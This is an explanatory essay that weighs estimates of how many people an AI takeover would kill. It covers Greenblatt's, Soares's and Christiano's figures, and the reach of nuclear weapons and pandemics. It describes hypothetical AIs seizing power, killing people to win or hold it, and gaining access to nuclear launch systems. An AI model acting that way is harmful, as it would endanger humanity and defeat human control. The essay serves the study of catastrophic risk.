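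In a reply to Soares's post, Paul Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. In a war, a lead of a few days could decide who ends up with most of the resources, so either side would risk losing them by taking the time to build carefully. Soares doubted that such wars would last long, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. Others in the discussion hoped that competition would help people, who could trade with one AI or play it off against another. One commenter replied that the European colonial powers had fought each other constantly and still conquered most of the peoples they met.

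### How little the AI would have to care

Soares says his post is about an AI that is utterly indifferent to people. When commenters pressed him, he acknowledged that the post's argument alone doesn't show that everyone will probably die, and that "a key further piece of argument" is that AIs are unlikely to care about people at all. He also said on Clearer Thinking that people "tend to die as a side effect" if AIs don't care about them and use the world's resources for their own ends.

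The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book defends this further claim. Its *Resources for Chapter 5* argues mainly that people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. The second point is much more doubtful. Developers train today's models on enormous amounts of human writing and then train them to be helpful, so it would be a little surprising if nothing resembling concern for people survived in any of their successors.

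In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI's preferences would affect one another, so a slight fondness for people wouldn't simply lead it to set aside a small share of the universe for them. Conservationists with the power to edit nature might well remove parasites and mosquitoes, and an AI that liked people might edit people. It might keep everyone apart so that they couldn't hurt each other, or build a small habitable world and rule it forever by the values of the 2020s. Yudkowsky and Soares call these illustrations rather than predictions, and think that very few kinds of caring lead to a wonderful future.

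They may be right about that, but it's a different claim, because people are alive in several of their examples. A species shut up in a terrarium is disempowered but not extinct. Soares wouldn't count it as survival if an AI replaced humanity with an improved copy, and most people would surely agree. He also told commenters that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting some small future, on a spare asteroid or in a zoo kept by aliens. He said he hadn't thought much about such possibilities because they mattered little to him compared with losing everything else.

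This is hard to reconcile with the confidence expressed elsewhere. MIRI says its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The book's supplement, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", though it adds that the title doesn't express complete certainty and compares it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Nobody would object to that warning because a few people survive poisoning. But the dispute here is about whether anyone would survive, and a very small amount of caring by the AI could matter a great deal to that. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources.

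## The case that many would die but some would probably survive

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes in September 2025, agrees with Soares that AIs with effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone. In their view, this would probably be a by-product of the AIs rapidly building factories and power plants after a takeover. Greenblatt disagrees with Soares about whether the AIs would have a reason to keep people alive. He guesses that about 25% of takeovers would lead to human extinction, and that a takeover would kill about 50% of people on average.

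"In expectation" means an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Greenblatt's estimate of half of today's population, or about four billion people, averages outcomes in which everyone dies with others in which hardly anyone does, so it isn't a prediction that a takeover would kill four billion. Both figures assume that a takeover has happened and don't measure how likely one is.

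The survivors Greenblatt has in mind are people the AI could have killed but chose to spare, rather than islanders it failed to reach, so he doesn't use the dispersal argument. In some versions, the AI would have to move the survivors into shelters while its factories boiled the oceans.

### How the estimates add up

Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if an AI takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI has altered them beyond recognition or copied them into a computer against their will, but as alive if they agreed to live on as computer copies. His 25% is therefore somewhat lower than an estimate for extinction in the ordinary sense, because a world containing only these voluntary copies would count as survival.

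Greenblatt considers three causes of death and puts most of the risk on industrial expansion. He starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, which he cuts to about 15% because some AIs might care much more than slightly. That gives a 72% chance (85% times 85%) that the AIs have a motive and that it is enough, so the expansion would kill a large share of humanity in the other 28% of takeovers. He lowers this to about 25% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly, and guesses that the expansion would kill everyone in 15% of takeovers.

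An AI might also want people dead, perhaps because so much of its training involves humans. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive. He puts the chance that this motive causes extinction at 4%.

The remaining cause is the takeover itself, because an AI might kill people to win power or to hold on to it. In takeovers where expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects this to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, but to kill everyone only 5% of the time. The chance of extinction is then

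15% + 4% + (85% × 5%) ≈ 23%,

which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes together, so the expected share of humanity killed is

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%.

The arithmetic is correct, but every input is a guess. Greenblatt acknowledges this, calling the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The result depends far more on the 85% than on the other numbers. Doubling the 5% for the takeover would add only about four percentage points to the chance of extinction, while lowering the 85% to 50% would add about thirty. Yet the 85% also has the least support, because Greenblatt ran out of time before discussing in detail why an AI would be motivated to spare people.

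In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, he has since raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%, and of the chance that it leads to something like extinction from 15% to about 25%. With the other inputs unchanged, the total is about a third.

Some readers thought Greenblatt had underestimated deaths from the takeover itself. One argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about a counterattack and, unlike the leaders of a human coup, wouldn't need anyone to rule over. Greenblatt replied that mass killing early on would provoke a stronger response, while mass killing near the end would hardly improve the AI's chances. He also asked how much safer an AI would be after killing 90% of people instead of 30%.

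### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt's main reason for expecting survivors is that keeping people alive would barely set back a dominant AI. He describes an AI that builds at full speed until it can make shelters for everyone, pauses while it moves people in, and then carries on. He thinks this would delay it by less than a year, and probably less than a month. Leaving the Earth habitable and doing more of the building in space would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one.

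These delays matter to an AI with ambitions beyond the solar system because the expansion of the universe is slowly carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that started later would lose some of them for good. But this takes billions of years, and Greenblatt thinks that with a short delay the AI would probably lose less than a billionth of everything it could ever obtain. It would give up far less by giving people a whole star later on than by delaying.

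Paul Christiano had already made much the same argument in reply to Soares's post. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference about humanity, for or against, would outweigh the gain. He therefore thought the main question was whether an AI would care a tiny amount, and complained that Soares had not addressed it. He put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%, rather than 99%. His estimate for extinction can't be higher than that, since extinction would also mean billions of deaths.

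Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on many causes, including the environment and gods they are fairly sure don't exist. The comparison is helpful, but it makes an AI seem a little too likely to spare people. Billions of people have different interests, so somebody will pay for almost anything. An AI, or a million copies of one, might have a much narrower range of interests.

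As Arnault's $77 shows, someone who can easily afford to pay still needs a motive to do so. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that expects humanity to survive but lose power, says the AIs must be aligned enough not to let humanity die out when saving it would take almost no resources. It suggests that training on human writing might produce that much alignment even if developers' deliberate efforts to align the AIs largely failed.

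### Payment from outside

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone else made it worthwhile. The other party might be an alien civilization that the AI expects to meet one day, or someone it can never contact. Decision theorists call the second kind of deal acausal trade, in which each side does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same. When a reader asked Greenblatt how much of his optimism came from deals of either kind and how much from kindness, he guessed 60% and 40%.

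*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes a bargain of this kind. Suppose that in some other possible world people solve alignment and become powerful. They could simulate AIs that have just taken over, and reward the ones that spare their humans. An AI that had really taken over couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. In the essay's example, sparing people costs the AI one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if its world is simulated. If *s* is the chance that it is in a simulation, sparing people pays whenever

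10 × *s* > 1 × (1 − *s*),

which is true when *s* is more than one in eleven. An AI that wanted only its own survival, or the completion of some limited task, would have even less reason to refuse, since one more planet would be of little use to it.

This argument is much weaker than the argument that sparing people would take few resources. Nobody has any evidence about what aliens would trade for, or whether an AI would find a threat from an imaginary world persuasive. Buyers might also want something other than living people. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes suggested that an AI would do better to store copies of everyone, because it could offer them to the widest range of buyers. Soares told Greenblatt that odds above 50% seemed too high for such a specific outcome, and that most versions of it would involve a step that people would call death.

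### When slight concern fails

Even an AI with some concern for people might let them die, and Greenblatt gives impatience as one reason. An AI might value the near future so much more than the distant future that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it wanted. Slight concern for people wouldn't make such an AI wait. He adds that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would be less interested in a long struggle for power and more willing to accept a deal from people.

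Competition is a more serious problem. If several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't agree to slow down, one that stopped to build shelters might lose a substantial share of its resources to the others. Each AI would then give up a lot by sparing people, even though sparing them would take only a tiny share of the AIs' combined resources. Christiano worries about wars between AIs for the same reason. His argument that keeping humans alive would take few resources holds for an AI with no rivals, or for AIs that can make and keep agreements, but it's far from obvious that a takeover would end in either situation.

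An AI that wanted to keep some people alive might also fail to do so, by mistake or because it never got round to it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing very small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these would take few resources. A construction company could easily afford to move a rare orchid from a site, for example, but might forget to do it. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better.

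An AI's slight concern for people would mainly protect them from being killed as a side effect of its other actions. It would do little to restrain an AI that needed to kill people to win, or one whose desire to see them dead was stronger than that concern. Greenblatt thinks people would survive in those cases only if keeping them alive were among the AI's main aims.

### Slight concern and slight preference

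Several critics accept that keeping humans alive would take only a small share of an AI's resources, but they don't think this does much to support Greenblatt's argument. One compares the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer a world with people in it but never choose that world, because it would always rather use the resources for something else. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, which an AI might want badly.

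In the discussion, Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI gives up a small share of what it has no matter how rich it becomes. He observes that people, even fairly utilitarian ones, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't care that humans were using some of it first. I think this is the right basis for the argument, but it makes the 85% depend on a feature of AI motives that nobody knows how to predict.

 

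One critical commenter was much less optimistic, putting the chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to keep people alive at no more than 10–15%. That estimate covered both concern for people and outsiders offering the AI something in return for sparing them. The commenter gave only about a 1% chance to concern surviving from training, reasoning that developers able to instil real care for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. Another commenter set upper limits of 50% for trade and about 25% for kindness, but expected the chances to be much lower.

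A simplified version of Greenblatt's sum shows how much this matters. For anyone to survive, the AI must have some reason to spare people (a chance of *p*), must not want them all dead (96%), and must not kill them all in the takeover (95%). If these are independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − (*p* × 0.96 × 0.95).

| Chance that the AI has some reason to spare people | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
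|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% |
| 62.5% (ceilings of 50% for trade and 25% for kindness) | 43% |
| 35% (Greenblatt's later figure for kindness alone) | 68% |
| 15% (upper end of the critic's range) | 86% |
| 10% (lower end) | 91% |

If we replace Greenblatt's figure with the critic's, extinction goes from an unlikely result of a takeover to by far the most likely one, and expected deaths rise from about half of humanity to more than 90%. A less pessimistic calculation keeps Greenblatt's original proportion, in which expansion kills everyone in three of every five cases where it kills a large share of people. The chance of extinction is then between 50% and 60%, but this fits poorly with his premise that nobody would survive an AI with no reason to spare them.

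The middle row damages Greenblatt's case more than the critic's rows do, because its 35% is his own estimate. In the discussion, he put the chance of sufficient kindness at about 35% and the chance that trade would be a sufficient incentive at about 75%, provided that the AI cared about such trades and nobody paid more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, very close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated, and the conditions on trade lower the figure further. Without trade, extinction becomes more likely than not, if only narrowly on the figure of roughly 50% for kindness that he gave elsewhere in the same discussion.

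Christiano would reject the critic's range. In his reply to Soares, he said he could see the chance of slight concern falling to 50%, but not to 10%, because he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify such confidence. This is a good objection to the 10% estimate, but it does little to support 85%.

### Whether half of humanity could die

John Clark Levin, in a critique of Greenblatt's notes, expects an AI catastrophe to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans beginning to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to end the threat. He also thinks that armies, hospitals and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and that deaths then rise very suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

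Overall, Levin estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That figure follows if all takeovers fall in the last two groups and the middle group loses half of humanity on average. But a takeover that killed almost nobody would belong in the first group, and counting some of those would lower the 89%. The 29% is also not an estimate of extinction, because it includes outcomes in which some people survive.

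The airliner comparison assumes much of what it needs to show. An airliner's passengers all hit the ground together, but humanity is spread across a planet, and past wars and plagues have often killed a large minority of a population. Levin's point about resistance is better, because resistance would give an AI a reason to kill people it would otherwise have ignored, though an AI with overwhelming power might find it just as easy to disarm them.

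### Christiano's warnings in 2026

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he now thinks the danger is close. AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Within six months of that point, he thinks, the field could improve its algorithms more than it has in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He bases his warning that "most people could die" on this prospect.

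A footnote in the statement gives estimates of 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years for the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Semafor described Christiano as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so these numbers mark a real change. They are estimates of losing control, and the statement gives no figure for deaths.

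In November Christiano told an audience in Toronto that "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death for most of them (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The most likely cause of death can still be less likely than all other causes combined. Heart disease, the leading cause in the United States, accounts for only about one death in five. At the same lecture, Christiano called an AI takeover something like a coin flip if developers went ahead as fast as they could. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). That is five times his September figure for one year, but it covers a wider range of harms, so he may not think a takeover has become five times as likely.

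Multiplying the chance of an AI takeover by Greenblatt's 25% chance that extinction would follow gives a rough forecast of extinction. If a loss of control amounts to a takeover, Christiano's 15% chance of losing control within three years implies a chance of just under 4% that control is lost in that time and extinction eventually follows. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Anyone who accepted both his figure and Greenblatt's would have to put the chance of a takeover in that decade above 40%, and higher still if the last deaths came long after the takeover, as Greenblatt thinks they might.

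## How much of humanity nuclear weapons could reach

The number of warheads limits what anyone could do with them, so an AI's motives matter less here than they do after a takeover. The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. About 2,440 of these were retired and waiting for dismantling. Armed forces held the other 9,745 for possible use, keeping most in storage and deploying 4,012 with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

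*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, nearly six times the present total. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old weapons, and the number available for use grew by roughly 130 in a year. These figures are all estimates because governments keep most of the real ones secret. The last treaty that produced official Russian and American numbers expired in February 2026. But an error of a few hundred warheads would hardly affect whether anyone could survive their use.

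Nuclear weapons can kill through blast and fire, through fallout, and through nuclear winter, which is global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from the fires. Blast and fire reach the fewest people. Nuclear winter could reach nearly everyone, but its severity is the hardest to predict.

### Blast, fire and fallout

The heat from a nuclear explosion can burn people and start fires kilometres away, and the shock wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires. At Hiroshima, about 13 square kilometres burned. Suppose each of today's 12,187 warheads, including the retired ones, devastated 200 square kilometres, about fifteen times as much. This figure is made up, but it is probably generous for a typical modern warhead. With no overlap, the devastated areas would total 2.4 million square kilometres, less than 2% of the world's land outside Antarctica.

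The share of people killed would be larger than the share of land hit, because more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities. In the largest war considered in a 2022 study of famine by Lili Xia and colleagues, 4,400 explosions directly kill 360 million people, about 5% of the population the study covered. Using more warheads would kill more people, but each extra warhead would add fewer deaths because the remaining people would live further apart.

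Fallout is radioactive material that an explosion lifts into the air and the wind carries away. The most dangerous part lands nearby within 24 hours, while smaller particles spread around the world and last longer, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress commissioned. The public's best-known picture of nuclear extinction comes from Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, in which fallout drifts south until the last people in Australia die.

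Real fallout weakens too fast for this to be likely. As a rule of thumb, its radiation drops to a tenth whenever the time since the explosion grows sevenfold, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth as strong as it was after one hour. Dust that took months to reach another hemisphere would lose most of its radioactivity on the way. Survivors would get more cancers and would have to avoid some areas for decades, but a population with a much higher cancer rate can still raise children. There is rather little recent research on fallout, however. Congress asked the National Academies only about other effects, and Xia's team also excluded fallout from its death estimates.

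### The claim that nuclear winter could end the species

Rain washes low-lying smoke out of the air within days or weeks, but soot from a very intense fire may rise much higher. Sunlight then warms the soot, and the warm air around it carries it up into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years because there is no rain. The soot blocks sunlight, making the ground darker, colder and drier all over the world.

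Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other scientists described this process in *Science* in December 1983. They calculated that a large war between the superpowers could bring freezing temperatures to continental interiors, even in summer. In a companion article, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues thought such a war might cause an extinction as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. In that case, they wrote, nobody could rule out human extinction. They doubted that scattered survivors would last long with a changed climate, high radiation and no working farms or institutions.

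This was a claim about what they couldn't rule out, and it depended on a chain of further harms after the cold, but many people took it as a prediction. The physicist Edward Teller, who worked at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, called Sagan a "propagandizer". But *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate* (Ross, 2025) points out that Teller didn't directly contradict the finding that the climate might cool. He argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know whether it would.

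A more damaging criticism came from climate researchers with no stake in building bombs. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that better models, which included heat stored in the oceans, predicted much milder cooling. They thought the chance of the apocalyptic outcome was now vanishingly small, but they still expected failed harvests to threaten a great many people. Ross writes that the large studies of the 1980s weakened the most extreme forecasts of freezing but supported the general conclusion that a superpower war would be a global catastrophe.

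Research revived in 2007 with newer climate models and the smaller arsenals of the time. Several of the original scientists found that a war between the United States and Russia could still cool the Earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age did, or more. People lived through that ice age, so cold alone doesn't imply extinction. But they had thousands of years to adjust and did not depend on harvests, whereas nuclear winter would arrive within weeks, and more than eight billion people now depend on harvests.

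### How many people would starve

The 2022 famine study is the usual source for the claim that nuclear war could kill most of humanity. Xia's team took six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, and used climate, crop and fishery models to work out how much food each country would have left. The smaller amounts came from imagined wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest from a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. Four of the six cases show the range:

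| Soot (million tonnes) | Explosions | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

With 5 million tonnes of soot, calories from the main crops fall by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, they fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fishing can't make up the difference, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

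In the worst case, about a billion of the study's 6.7 billion people (it used 2010 population figures) remain after subtracting the direct deaths and everyone without food. In most countries less than a quarter of the population survives, though a few, such as Australia and New Zealand, lose much less of their food. This is an enormous catastrophe, but the death toll is far short of the 99% in the dispersal argument, let alone 100%.

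The death estimates depend on human behaviour as well as on soot. Xia's team estimated that 2.5 billion people could starve after 47 million tonnes of soot, assuming that countries stop trading food and people keep feeding half of the usual grain to livestock. With the same amount of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people instead ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly across the world. But nobody should expect perfect sharing after a nuclear war.

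Other assumptions make the estimates too low. The study leaves out damage to roads, ports and power supplies, and assumes that each country distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible. Its count also stops after two years, before harvests reach their lowest point. More people would probably die in the third and fourth years, though a tenth of the normal harvest could still feed hundreds of millions.

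Unequal sharing of food would be terrible for most people but could make extinction less likely. If a country with enough food for a tenth of its population divided it equally, everyone would starve, whereas a tenth of the people would live if they kept it for themselves. A famine would kill everyone only if no group anywhere could keep enough food to last until the sunlight returned. In the models, the worst of the cooling comes in the first few years and most of the recovery happens within about a decade.

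Survivors might also produce food in new ways. The research group ALLFED studies "resilient foods", which could replace ordinary farming when there is little sunlight. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes this work and calls for field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions, which would give better evidence than models alone. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* considers whether such foods could provide a balanced diet after a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. One of its main uncertainties is how much industry, energy and trade would be left. Without them, resilient foods would probably feed far fewer people, but a small surviving population would also need far less food.

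### How much soot would rise

Xia's team took its soot amounts from earlier research instead of modeling the fires, so its famine estimates are only as reliable as those amounts. Scientists broadly agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole Earth, but they disagree about how much would get there.

The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) contrasts Xia's results with those of Jon Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and less severe consequences. Reisner's team, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated the fires after a regional nuclear war and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it. Scientists who predict more soot replied that the simulated area contained much less fuel than a dense city. A fire with more fuel produces more soot and lifts it higher, so the amount of fuel assumed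 can change the result a great deal.

Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere as the sun warmed it, and stayed there for months. This supports the explanation of how soot climbs. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot there, and the worst case in the famine study has 7,500 times as much. They also burned trees, while the dispute is mainly about burning buildings.

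Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross, who sides with the civilian scientists, thinks this split reflects each institution's interests, because severe nuclear winter would make a first strike look suicidal and so weaken the case for weapons designed to carry one out. That is a good reason for outsiders to check the laboratories' work, but it isn't evidence of how high smoke rises. Ross also complains that the laboratories, which have far more money, don't collaborate with civilian scientists on experiments that both sides would accept.

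The National Academies' committee examined each step from the first explosion to the effects on society, but it did no modelling of its own and did not decide which of the competing findings was right. It described knowledge of how the climate would respond as relatively robust, and knowledge of fires and human behaviour as much weaker. Uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next, so a small disagreement about fires can become a very large one about famine. The committee recommended that different teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

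It also says that earlier studies often assumed wars that were too big. Its scenarios involve 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and a single one, and assume that countries use about half of their stockpiles. The worst case in the famine study involves more than twice as many explosions as the largest of these, and more warheads than all countries now have deployed. This makes that worst case look less likely in an ordinary war, but it is less reassuring about a misaligned AI. Governments hold weapons back partly to defend themselves against other countries, and an AI trying to kill everyone might have no such reason.

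Newer work has filled in some details but has not settled the dispute. The National Academies found that scientists know much less about what would burn in cities than about what burns in forests. *COMBUST* (2025) helps by estimating the mass of combustible material in buildings across the mainland United States. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war should report in 2027. Its study is the UN's first on the environmental effects since 1988.

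Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations of wars that produce 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot to estimate the effect on skin cancer. Even the smaller, regional war causes thousands of extra deaths over about a century, because the exposure raises a person's risk for life. This harm would affect people in countries that no bomb or fallout had reached. But skin cancer kills only a small share of the people exposed, mostly after they could have had children, so by itself it would do little to cause extinction.

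### Why RAND expects survivors

Vermeer's team at RAND assumed that an AI could launch every warhead in the world. This probably overstates what an AI could use, since a fifth of the warheads are retired and most of the rest are in storage. Vermeer still expected some people to survive, and gave three reasons in Scientific American. The explosions couldn't hit everyone because people are too spread out. There are too few warheads to fully irradiate all of the world's usable farmland. Even the worst fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

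The point about explosions follows from the number of warheads, the area each can destroy and where people live, all of which are known fairly well. The point about farmland depends on how fallout spreads and decays, which scientists have measured in hundreds of nuclear tests. Both points would hold whichever side is right about soot, but they apply to today's arsenals and would be weaker if arsenals grew back to their 1986 size.

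The comparison with the asteroid does depend on the disputed modelling, because comparing the ash from a war with the ash from an impact requires an estimate of how much would burn. It is also the least convincing of Vermeer's reasons, because a nuclear winter could be milder than the disaster that killed the dinosaurs and still kill every human. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, scholars disagree about whether people would survive an impact of that size, and some expect that a few populations would. If those scholars are right, a smaller disaster should leave survivors too. People also have a better chance than the dinosaurs had because they can store food, make clothes and burn fuel.

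RAND's conclusion holds whether Reisner's team or Xia's team is right. There would be less soot and more survivors if Reisner's team is right, and even in the worst case modelled by Xia's team, about a billion people would be alive after two years. The conclusion would fail only if the effects were far worse than either team has estimated. That is possible, since neither has modelled the use of every warhead in the world, but the National Academies note that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough.

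Published assessments of whether nuclear war could cause human extinction are fairly similar. The Sociable quotes the RAND report as saying there is "no plausible way" it could. Vermeer's later article is slightly more cautious, saying that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would "most likely" fall short of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but they warn that it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. "Unlikely" seems more accurate than "no plausible way" because, although there is strong evidence that many people would survive the first few years, much less research addresses whether their descendants would still be alive centuries later.

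### Human authority over launch

To use any of these weapons, an AI would need access to launch systems that states keep under human authority. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control that decision. Kristensen and Korda note that the UN General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution specifically on the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command systems.

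The two statements cover only four of the nine nuclear-armed states, and neither they nor the resolution are binding treaties. Outsiders also can't easily check whether states comply. Kristensen and Korda write that AI already contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems. They report a general assumption that it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it has no authority to launch. Secrecy makes that assumption hard to confirm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review and detailed records for AI used near nuclear weapons, so that people keep meaningful control.

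Concern about AI in nuclear weapons systems is reasonable even if extinction is unlikely. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, argue that AI in or around nuclear weapons is much more likely to lead to a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons such as armed drones. But they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people (about one in 8,200) across several regions, so someone could accept their argument and still expect more than 99.9% of humanity to survive.

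Human authority would also offer little protection after a takeover, because the AI would already control the governments that held that authority. It is unclear whether such an AI would want a nuclear war. Sagan argued in the 1980s that a nuclear attack would endanger the attacking country even if its enemy never fired back, because the attack itself would cause a nuclear winter. Later researchers called this self-assured destruction. A commenter on *nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* doubts that human planners give this danger much weight, because they may already regard losing all their major cities as about the worst thing that could happen.

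Famine would not deter an AI in the way Sagan had in mind, because an AI does not need food. But an AI that still depended on power stations and human workers would have its own reason to avoid a large nuclear war.

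## How much of humanity a pandemic could reach

An attacker using nuclear weapons needs a warhead for every place it wants to destroy, but one using an infectious disease doesn't have to release it everywhere, because people carry it from town to town and across oceans. This is the main reason disease comes up so often in discussions of how everyone might die.

Suppose each infected person passes a disease to two others. If every contact were with someone new, the number of new infections would pass eight billion in the 33rd round. Real outbreaks fall short of this because infected people increasingly meet others who have already had the disease. In the standard textbook model, the whole population mixes evenly, nobody takes precautions, and recovery brings immunity. The share *z* of people who eventually catch the disease is then given by

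*z* = 1 − e^(−*R* × *z*),

where *R* is the number of people each case infects at the start. With *R* = 2, *z* is about 80%, so a fifth of the population (some 1.6 billion people today) would never catch it.

A better reason to expect survivors, which the model leaves out, is that frightened people avoid each other. If everyone in this example halved their contacts, each case would infect only one other person and the outbreak would stop growing. The deadlier a pandemic looked, the harder people would try to avoid it. But they would have to notice it in time and keep their distance for as long as the disease was around.

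### The worst pandemics on record

Most of these estimates come from Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023). The range for 1918 is from ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes of human extinction, and the COVID-19 estimate is from *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025).

| Pandemic | Deaths | Share of population |
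|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | about 50 million in Europe | 50–60% of Europe |
| Epidemics and conquest in the Americas, 1492–1600 | about 48 million | about 90% of the Indigenous population |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 1–5% of the world |
| HIV/AIDS, 1981–2022 | 33 million | about 0.4% of the world |
| COVID-19, to June 2024 | about 27 million | about 0.3% of the world |

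COVID-19's toll works out at one death for every 300 people, roughly three times the figure Marcus uses. Even so, none of these pandemics came close to killing everyone. The worst was in the Americas, where the Indigenous population fell from about 54 million to 5.6 million over a century. Many different diseases contributed to that decline, as did war, conquest and slavery. It is the best evidence that disease can help to kill most of the people on a continent, but millions of people survived.

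The figure for the Black Death is disputed because historians worked it out from places with good written records and assumed that the rest of Europe suffered about as much. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with fossil pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands. Medieval farming needed a lot of workers, so a region that lost half its people should have grown much less grain afterwards. Grain pollen fell sharply in some of the 21 regions studied, but held steady or rose in others. Pollen is only an indirect measure of deaths, since newcomers could have taken over the fields of the dead. But it is good evidence that the plague largely spared parts of Europe, even though people traded and travelled across the continent and nobody would know what caused the disease for centuries.

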